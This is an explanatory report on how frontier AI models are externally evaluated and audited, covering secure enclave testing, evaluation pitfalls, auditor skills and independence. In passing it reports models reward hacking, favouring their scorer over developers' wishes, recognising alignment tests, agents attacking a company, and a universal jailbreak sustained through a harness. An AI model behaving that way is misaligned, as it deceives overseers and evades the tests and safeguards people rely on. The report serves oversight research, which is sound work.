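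Both sides sent their material in encrypted form to an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The enclave also had to run Google's code, which contains trade secrets. AVERI needed to know that this code would not copy the questions and send them to Google, but Google did not want AVERI to read all of it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Google could black out parts of the code, but those parts could use only approved operations, none of which could access the network. This let AVERI approve the code without reading all of it. Once both sides had agreed, the enclave confirmed that it was running the approved code and put the questions to the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions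 nor the answers. AVERI decrypted and marked the answers itself.

The protection was incomplete. MINT Research reports that the partners could not restrict or inspect all the code, because rebuilding the model from open components would have taken too much engineering, and that AVERI accepted this limitation. Google's services also signed and verified the proof that the enclave was running the right code. So AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than if it had sent its questions in the usual way.

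The test was modest. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models, and it was about a year old by then. It fitted on a single graphics processor, which the largest models do not. The test was still an advance on the 2024 pilot, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2 as a stand-in, with five rows of public biology questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that pilot as a test of whether the method was practical. By 2026 the extra computing cost was reportedly under 5 per cent, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

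AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed. The method is also of limited use for evaluations that need more than a model's answers, because an evaluator cannot examine the model's inner workings while the developer hides them.

### Biology, cyberattack and autonomy

Specialist outsiders and government institutes are best placed to design tests for chemical and biological risk and interpret the results. Developers run many such tests themselves, with help from expert panels and groups such as SecureBio. The hard part is distinguishing textbook microbiology from help that would get a malicious person past a real obstacle. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio's AI team has moved from asking what models know about biology to asking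 whether they make people more able to do harm.

Uplift studies are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people with a task, because they compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and hard to design, so the UK institute uses them to decide what level of model skill should cause concern, then tests for that level with cheaper automated evaluations. Developers still play an important part in elicitation because they know best how to get the most out of their models.

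Cyber tests are easier to automate. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system, and a program can check whether it succeeded, so developers can run these exercises often. Government institutes also run their own, as do security firms such as Irregular, which tested GPT-5. Their experience matters most in interpreting the scores. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether an exercise tests real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. The UK institute has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about its ability in others. Developers can run the exercises, but people who know how attacks happen should choose them and judge the results.

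Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. An outsider with its own set of tasks, such as METR, can measure this fairly well if it has enough time and an early version of the model. It is harder to measure how much a model speeds up AI research, because much of the evidence is in the developer's internal records and its staff's experience. The developer also has a lot to gain from a low estimate. The Forum's example of when outsiders should repeat the developer's tests is a model that falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research. The best evaluator of a model's effect on AI research is an outsider with access to the developer's internal data.

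### Deception and safeguards

Developers and outside groups such as Apollo Research test whether models deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them. They usually test the model at or near the end of training. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that this is too late because signs of scheming might appear halfway through training and be gone or hidden by the end.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the finished model. With the lightest access, they would test intermediate versions of the model. They could also examine the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks. With the deepest access, they would review how the developer responded to each warning sign. For example, a developer might respond to suspicious reasoning by training the model to write more innocent reasoning. Each correction could be sensible, but together they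 might teach the model to conceal what it is doing.

Apollo has some evidence that intermediate versions differ. It tested versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3, which it had fine-tuned further for the experiment. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version favoured the program that scored it over the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. This result comes from one scenario and one run without safety training, so we cannot infer from it how often such changes occur. Although Apollo hopes to carry out training-run assessments itself, its argument about who should do the work is persuasive, because outsiders cannot check what happened in training unless they see the records. The developer's staff should collect this evidence, and outside specialists should help to judge it.

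Several outside teams with different backgrounds test safeguards better than one, provided that the developer stays closely involved to fix each weakness and have the testers try again. Developers, the UK institute and outside testers all try to get past a model's refusals and filters, for example with trick prompts or conversations that gradually weaken its resistance. The safeguards must be on for this work, although evaluators need them off when measuring dangerous skills. The Forum points out that success depends heavily on the tester's skill and imagination. Even an expert team may miss an attack that users find after release.

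### Risk reports, company practice and incidents

A risk report combines all these results into an argument, and reviewing one takes more judgement than any single test. The Forum lists common faults to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will not try a simple trick. The reviewer should be an outsider because the developer has much to gain from a favourable verdict. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports as an outsider, and in May 2026 it published an original and an updated review and explained the differences.

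Anthropic asked SecureBio to review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report. The task suited SecureBio's expertise, since in such chapters Anthropic describes how someone might make a weapon, what its models can do, how people use them, and how large the remaining risk is. Few past cases exist for comparison with novel weapons, so a reviewer needs to know biology well to judge whether the assumed route to harm is realistic and whether the tests cover its hardest steps. The terms of publication were less suitable because SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers should give less weight to the absence of criticism in a published SecureBio review.

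Biological knowledge is also not enough to assess all of Anthropic's case. Part of the case concerns safeguards, including whether outsiders have found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A biologist who attacked the public version of the model would probably have met a working filter. To find the gap, someone had to list all the ways of reaching the model and check whether the filters covered each one.

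That is the work of an auditor of company practice, and very few people do it at frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors concentrated on models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. Brundage and colleagues also describe several ways a sound test of one model can give a false picture of the company. Auditors may test the best-known product while a riskier version is in use elsewhere. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its weights easy to steal, and a thief could then use the model without any of the safeguards.

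An internal audit function is well suited to look for such problems all year because it can follow changes as they happen. Outside auditors should also check periodically, since the company has a strong interest in a clean result. These auditors need records and interviews more than advanced knowledge of AI. Private firms have long done similar work in other industries.

After an incident, the developer has to act first, because it holds the logs and must stop the damage. But it also has the most to lose from the findings, so someone else should set the scope of the investigation. When outsiders investigated the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training.

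| Type of evaluation | Who does it now | Who is best placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Developers during training, outsiders near release | Developers for routine runs, outsiders with secret questions for the version to be released | The tests must run often, but questions can leak |
| Chemical and biological risk | Developers, expert panels, SecureBio, government institutes | Outside specialists and government institutes, with the developer's help on elicitation | The knowledge is rare and partly secret |
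| Cyberattack capability | Developers, security firms, government institutes | Developers to run exercises, security specialists and governments to choose and interpret them | Scores are easy to produce but hard to relate to real attacks |
| Autonomy and AI research ability | Developers and METR | Outsiders, with internal data for AI research | The developer holds the evidence and gains from a low estimate |
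| Alignment and deception | Developers, Apollo, METR | Developers to record what happens in training, outside specialists to judge it | Warning signs may disappear before release |
| Safeguards testing | Developers, the UK institute, outside testers | Several outside teams, with the developer fixing faults between rounds | Different attackers find different weaknesses |
| Review of a risk report | METR and SecureBio, for Anthropic | Outsiders who are free to publish | The verdict takes judgement and matters greatly to the developer |
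| Audit of company practice | Very few people | Internal audit all year, outside auditors periodically | The work needs company records, and auditors know the methods from other industries |
| Incident investigation | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Outsiders, with a scope that the developer does not set | The developer holds the logs and has the most to lose |

### How much a reader can conclude

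Even the right evaluator can support only a limited conclusion after a few weeks' work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader can conclude if they find no fault | What could still be wrong |
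|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks to a few months, largely trusting what the company tells them | The system has no glaring problems that standard tests would reveal | Skills that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months examining systems and records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, or sophisticated fraud |
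| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with access to all models and decisions | The claims are very likely true, and there are no large secret training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Check hardware and records continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

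Auditors at the lower two levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, and have little chance of catching a company that sets out to deceive them. A conclusion at AAL-1 also goes out of date quickly because it covers one system at one time, and it provides little information about the rest of the company.

Audits that provide more confidence cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. With prompt investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both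 dates.

On this scale, much of what developers call external testing ranks low. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were too short even for AAL-1. The questions in the AVERI-Google test were unusually well protected, but AVERI examined only one model's answers, not the company, so the test does not qualify as an AAL-1 audit either. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, comes closer to AAL-2, but it covered only one of the risks a full audit would have to examine.

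## What skills and training does an auditor need?

An auditor of frontier AI needs to know how to evaluate a machine-learning model, how the model could do harm in a field such as biology or hacking, how to audit, and how to handle dangerous or secret material. Which of these matters most depends on the job. Someone who looks for gaps in a company's filters mostly needs auditing skills, while someone who measures a model's hacking ability mostly needs to understand model evaluation and hacking. But an auditor who lacks any of the four can be confidently wrong or cause harm with an accurate report.

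### Testing a model properly

To measure a dangerous skill, an evaluator has to get the model to perform at its best. With early chatbots, this mostly meant asking good questions. Current models use tools and work through long tasks, so their scores also depend on the "harness" (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model). OpenAI reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved important details as the task grew longer. An evaluator whose harness lacks this feature will underestimate the model on such tasks.

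The number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write during a test also affects its performance. OpenAI cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose an attack on a company's network has ten stages, and a developer will strengthen its safeguards if the model completes all ten in at least 30 per cent of attempts. One team uses a basic harness, with which the model sometimes loses track of a password it found earlier. The model has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each stage, so its chance of completing the attack is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of ten). Another team tests the same model with a harness that keeps track of such details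 and retries failed commands. This raises the chance at each stage to 95 per cent and the chance of completing the attack to about 60 per cent. Only the second team's result is above the developer's 30 per cent threshold for strengthening its safeguards.

Even an 11 per cent success rate might be alarming, because an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs $100, a success costs about $930 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report that score as a lower bound.

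A competent evaluator decides what claim a test should support before choosing the tools. A basic harness is reasonable if the only question is which of two models is better, because both should then work under the same conditions. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, since many users use the models that way, but evaluators also need enough skill to notice when the developer's tools make a model perform worse than it could.

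Poor statistics can make a model look more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises new outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It says that adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result. That result will average about 63 per cent, although the model would score about 50 per cent on new questions.

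To avoid this, the Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to get a feel for the model and typically 70 to 80 per cent to tune the prompts. They do not look at the remaining 20 to 30 per cent until the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share.

Evaluators also need to read transcripts, because a score doesn't show how the model got it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from "reward hacking", exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

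A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that a high score could block its release or lead to training that would remove the skill. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so its scores gave little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52 per cent of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. The high scores are therefore less reassuring than they appear. The Network adds that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

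| Mistake or problem | Effect on the model's apparent ability | How an evaluator can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tools or too small a budget | Too low | See whether the score rises with better tools or a larger budget |
| Unnoticed refusals | Too low | Read failed runs and count the refusals |
| Faulty tasks, for example with a missing file | Usually too low | Inspect the tasks by hand |
| A degraded copy of the model | Usually too low | Compare a small sample with the developer's published scores |
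| Tuning on the final questions | Too high | Keep a separate set of questions for the final test |
| Reward hacking | Too high | Read successful runs and switch off internet access where the task does not need it |
| Questions the model saw in training | Too high | Use private or newly written questions |
| A model that recognises the test | Too high or too low | Look for signs in its reasoning and report them |

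According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that even evaluators with few resources should carry out some of these checks, such as transcript analysis. But an evaluator who has mastered the Network's guide is still a beginner, because the guide covers running existing automated tests but not designing new ones, interpreting the results, attacking safeguards, or running studies with human participants.

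### Knowing the subject, the craft and the dangers

Without domain knowledge, an evaluator may run a technically sound test of the wrong thing. When UK AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak that elicited forbidden answers across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that maintained the jailbreak throughout a long exchange. Testers who knew less about attacks might have tried a few simple prompts and concluded that the safeguards worked. As OpenAI points out, such a test shows only that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

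Marking also takes domain knowledge. The Network recommends checking a sample of an AI model's marks against human judgements, but in a biology test this check is worth little unless the humans know biology.

Audit craft means knowing what evidence to ask for, which samples to take, when to doubt an answer and how to record the work. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Some could not escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred, which clearly violated the standard. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the case to show how badly an audit can fail. The case does not show whether the auditors missed the violations or ignored them.

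Experienced factory auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are working on the day they visit. An AI auditor needs similar habits, such as choosing which logs to read instead of accepting the company's selection. METR showed the same care when it spotted the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Auditors also have to document their own work. The Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the code and all the settings, because otherwise nobody may be able to interpret or repeat the test.

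Good documentation can conflict with security. The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of what they asked and what the model answered. If the model's safeguards were off during a biology test, these logs may contain the instructions the safeguards exist to block, and an evaluator who stores them carelessly could help the people the test was meant to guard against. Evaluators who are careless with secret test questions can spoil the test for future models, and those who leak a developer's secrets could lose their access. When a model can run its own code, evaluators also need to confine it to a "sandbox", an isolated environment that stops it from affecting other systems.

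Evaluators have no settled rule on how much to publish about dangerous findings. UK AISI lists this among the questions that the Network's members and companies left open when they met in 2025. Sharing a method lets others check a result, but it may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Evaluators therefore need someone who can judge what a hostile reader could do with each detail.

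### Why it usually takes a team

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025 about AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems and the claims about them deserve trust. The interviewees named technical skill, law and policy, and risk management as the three essential areas. They generally agreed that one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each.

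The three areas leave out secure handling, perhaps because few of the interviewees worked on dangerous capabilities. The study lists a field for 13 of them, and only two of those evaluated models. Others audited algorithms, set standards or provided training. The case for a team is stronger for frontier models, because the work may need a biologist or a hacker as well as the people Groves and colleagues had in mind.

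An engineer on an audit team may not know how to turn a legal requirement into a test, and a lawyer may not understand what a test result implies. Groves and colleagues therefore count the ability to explain one's work to other specialists as a skill in itself. They also warn that assurance firms may need to hire more people than they can afford. A small evaluator can bring in a biologist for a single project, but someone on the permanent staff has to know enough to recognise when a project needs one.

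### What training and experience achieve

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. No study of AI auditors is of comparable size. One of the world's largest social auditing companies carried out the factory audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that wanted to know about working conditions at their suppliers. The researchers counted violations in areas such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety, and compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

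Audit teams reported more violations when their best-trained member had taken more courses at the auditing company. Each additional course was associated with 0.14 more violations, so teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than those whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret labour law and detect manipulated payrolls.

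Experience also helped, but each extra year added less. The study's rounded coefficients imply that the benefit peaked when the team's longest-serving member had been with the company for roughly nine years. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no statistically significant difference, though only about 13 per cent of teams had one. Training in a particular certification scheme, such as SA8000, also had no detectable effect.

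Audit teams with both men and women reported 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer than other teams. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look for the same things as last time or grow too close to the managers.

These results are good evidence that practical training matters, but they do not prove that it causes auditors to find more violations. The company did not assign auditors at random, although it told the researchers that it chose them mainly for their languages and availability. The study also measured how many violations auditors reported, and nobody knows how many there were, so a team that reported more may have been more thorough or merely stricter.

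The findings apply best to audits of company practice, where an AI auditor, like a factory auditor, visits a site, interviews staff and checks records against a list of requirements. They apply less well to model evaluations, which rely more on judgement and change much faster. One expert whom Groves and colleagues interviewed estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for other generative models. Nine years of experience may therefore be worth less to a model evaluator than to a factory auditor, and training in current methods is probably more useful than another degree.

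### Degrees, track records and certificates

A client hiring an auditor can look at degrees, published evaluations, past audits and professional certificates. A degree in biology or statistics is good evidence that someone knows the field, but not that the person can elicit a model's full capabilities or detect a misleading answer from a company.

Published evaluations are more informative because readers can see the evaluator's choices. In a good report, the evaluator states what claim the test was meant to support, which harness and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating and refusals. METR's correction of its GPT-5.4 estimate is evidence of competence because METR looked for errors in its own result and published what it found. Past audits are the most direct evidence that someone can do audit work, but many are confidential, and a long client list does not show whether the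 auditor found anything the clients had missed.

Certificates for individuals are the hardest to interpret. Groves and colleagues describe several schemes. BABL AI and ForHumanity train AI auditors and certify them under their own programmes. The International Association of Privacy Professionals draws on its experience of training privacy professionals to offer a course and a certificate in AI governance, which suit people who manage AI within a company. The International Association for Algorithm Auditors offers training and codes of conduct.

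Such training can teach governance, risk management and professional ethics, which are useful for auditing company practice. A certificate in these subjects is weak evidence that someone can evaluate a model for biological risk or deception. Groves and colleagues warn that people with a general certificate may overestimate their competence in a specialised field and declare a system safe when it is not. They recommend certificates with separate tracks, so that auditors can show expertise in a particular method or type of system.

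Nearly all the practitioners interviewed saw some benefit in certificates, but they had doubts about how certificates would work. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell which was which. Another said that many experienced people do not need one. If those people don't get certified, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Several worked for bodies that sell audits or training, which is a reason for some caution about their general support for certification.

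The UK government reached a similar view in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which drew on a market analysis, commissioned research, and roundtables with industry, regulators, quality bodies and assurance providers. Officials found that certificates in AI assurance already existed but that their quality was difficult to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that checks whether certifiers are competent. It was also unclear what combination of skills an assurance professional should have, which makes it hard to design a good exam.

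### The case against early licensing

Certification is voluntary, but licensing would bar unlicensed people from working as auditors. This would protect clients from incompetent auditors and let a regulator punish bad ones. Two of the practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who break professional norms.

The main objection to licensing auditors is that nobody yet knows what they should have to prove. The UK government thinks it "may be premature" to set up a regulated professional body immediately. Standards are still developing, so an exam based on them could suggest agreement where there is none and could quickly go out of date. Someone who qualified when evaluators mostly asked chatbots questions might know little about harnesses, budgets or models that recognise a test.

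Formal requirements can also lead auditors to measure the wrong thing. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies how auditors must measure bias. Several practitioners in Groves and colleagues' study criticised the law for ignoring accuracy, since an unbiased tool can still make bad decisions. Others thought that even an imperfect law helps make audits normal. A poor measure could do more harm in frontier AI, because a licensed auditor's approval might reassure people about a dangerous model.

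Licensing would also reduce the supply of auditors, which is already too small. It could favour large firms that can afford the training and fees over the small non-profits that have much of the experience in frontier evaluation. A licence for auditors of company practice would be easier to justify than one for model evaluators, because the skills are older and change more slowly. The UK government likewise suggests auditing as a possible starting point for professional certification because it is relatively mature.

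The UK government has set up a consortium whose first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with certification or registration to follow. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the work on professionalisation, and UK AISI contributes to the work on measurement. UK AISI's involvement may help ensure that the consortium addresses frontier skills, which a general profession could easily neglect.

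### Too few qualified people

According to the UK government's roadmap, 524 companies in the country's wider AI assurance market employ about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 each. Even so, assurance providers told the government that they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills. Imperial College London reports a similar problem among users of AI in British defence and security, whose lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure has been one of the most critical barriers to adoption.

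Only a small part of this workforce can probably evaluate frontier models. The 12,500 include people who work on ordinary business systems and assurance software, and many of them have probably never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees, and it would be hard to find even that many who can elicit dangerous capabilities or assess a biological threat.

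Demand may also grow quickly. The UK government thinks its assurance market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. If employment grew at the same rate, the market would need more than 230,000 people. The forecast is optimistic, and each audit may need fewer people because of automation, but training at the present scale would probably not be enough.

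Recruiting from other professions could relieve part of the shortage. Some practitioners in Groves and colleagues' study thought that people who had done assurance work in finance or cybersecurity were the best suited to bring assurance methods to AI. These recruits already know how to collect evidence and question a client, and could start with audits of company practice. It is harder to recruit people who can bring out a model's full abilities and recognise when it games a test, because few other professions teach these skills. New evaluators have to learn them by working on capable models, often alongside the few people who already have the experience.

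## When is an external auditor independent?

An external auditor is independent when it has no financial, personal or operational ties that could change what it looks for or reports. Hardly any auditor fully meets this standard. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned how by working for or alongside a developer, so a competent auditor is likely to have some connection to the company it examines. Readers therefore need to know which ties an auditor has and how strong they are.

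Readers can seldom tell whether a conflict of interest changed an auditor's report, because they cannot compare it with the one an auditor without the conflict would have written. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), instead has staff write down each potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This test is sensible, but METR's staff apply it to their own organization.

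### Ties that can change a finding

An auditor that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason to soften its wording or leave out a test that might embarrass the developer. A contract can rule out fees that depend on the findings, but the developer can still hire someone else next time.

A developer's freedom to choose whether to rehire an evaluator can give the evaluator a large financial incentive to report favourably, even if no single fee depends on a finding. Suppose, for illustration, that after each audit a developer has a 90 per cent chance of rehiring an evaluator whose reports are always favourable, and a 60 per cent chance of rehiring one whose reports are always critical. The favourable evaluator can expect nine more audits on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and the critical one 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). At $500,000 per audit, the favourable evaluator would expect to earn $3.75 million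 more.

An auditor can have more money at stake in its other business with the developer than in the audit fee. For example, an auditor that also sells services built on the developer's models needs its customers to believe that those models are safe. Even if the staff who run the tests have no role in sales, their managers might have one.

An auditor who owns shares in a developer gains when the company does well. This matters most when the company is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November 2026, because a critical report could then lower the share price. A conflict can also arise when a developer owns shares in an auditor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic has kept its stake,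 it owns part of a company that assesses its main rival. The public announcements give no information about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Former employees of a developer make valuable auditors because they know where to look for problems. But they may be lenient with old colleagues, or have to judge work they helped produce. One researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by the non-profit Transluce that evaluated the same model.

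The prospect of a job at the developer may influence an evaluator more than a past job there, because the developer can still withhold the new one. During METR's 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Donors can connect an evaluator to a developer even if no money passes between the two. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up organisations to evaluate AI. A donor with a stake in a developer might lose money if an evaluator's report damaged the company. But many of these charities exist because their founders fear a catastrophe from AI, and the charities may prefer to fund evaluators who find danger. Shared donors could bias a report either way. They could also narrow the range of dangers that evaluators look for, if they all pay for work on the same few.

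Free computing credits are a form of payment. They cost the developer relatively little, but an evaluator may be unable to afford its tests without them. The amount of credit can also change a result, even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgement, because a model often performs better when it can use more tokens. A developer that gives an evaluator too few credits can therefore make its model look safer than it is.

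The wish to be invited back affects even evaluators who accept no money or credits, because only the developer can let them test an unreleased model. Evaluators have no uniform rules to follow, and they work in what NPR calls "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. A developer can use access to reward evaluators and to shape their work while it is under way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

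### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether such ties corrupt audits comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

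The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The first group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so choosing better auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

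The plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the largest polluters. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from central payment alone.

Central payment would be the easiest part of Gujarat's system to copy for AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and someone else could pay the evaluators from it. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same standard measurements, whereas only a handful of groups can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A public body could still draw lots among three or four qualified groups in one field, but random assignment is impossible where only one group has the necessary knowledge.

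Re-checks would work for some evaluations. A second team could read a random sample of the first team's transcripts, or repeat an automated test if the developer kept the same version of the model. A judgement about a whole risk report is much harder to re-check. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a known answer to compare their findings against. Researchers can create one by planting a fault in a model, but evaluators paid to find planted faults might neglect other kinds.

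The regulator in Gujarat could also penalize plants for readings above the limit, so honest audits gave heavy polluters a reason to clean up. But an AI developer that works with evaluators voluntarily may receive an honest report and release the model anyway. Copying the whole audit system might therefore make reports more truthful without making models safer.

The size of the effect may not carry over either. Many auditors in Gujarat recorded numbers they must have known were wrong, and there is no comparable evidence of falsification by frontier AI evaluators. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, but we can't use it to estimate how strongly AI evaluators respond.

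### The rules now on offer

Three recent documents propose rules for the independence of AI evaluators. The newest is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation and research organisations. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask developers to use several evaluation organisations and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.

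The Forum's own standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. It applies to individual evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 covers whether evaluators had enough access, computing power and time, were free to choose their methods, and were open about how they worked.

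Brundage and colleagues write about audits of whole companies. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Of the three, only they ask for cooling-off periods, during which people leaving a developer may not audit, or people leaving an audit firm may not join a developer.

| Subject | The evaluators' letter | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
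|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | No frontier developer may own or govern the evaluator | The developer under test may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Auditors must be free from commercial and political influence |
| Fees and other business | No reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business | Evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest | Companies and auditors disclose financial relationships, and the field urgently explores new ways to pay |
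| Changing jobs | No specific rule | The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Control over the work | The evaluator has full editorial control | The evaluator decides on scope, methods and how to present results | Auditors set their own criteria, and the company can correct factual errors |

The letter has the strictest rules on business relationships. It would exclude many consulting firms that AEF-1 would allow, provided they disclosed their other contracts and the developer did not control them. Brundage and colleagues are strictest about the individual evaluators. A sound set of rules would include both a ban on other business with the developer and a cooling-off period for evaluators, because the ban does little about an evaluator who expects a job offer and the cooling-off period doesn't address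 a firm that sells the developer's products.

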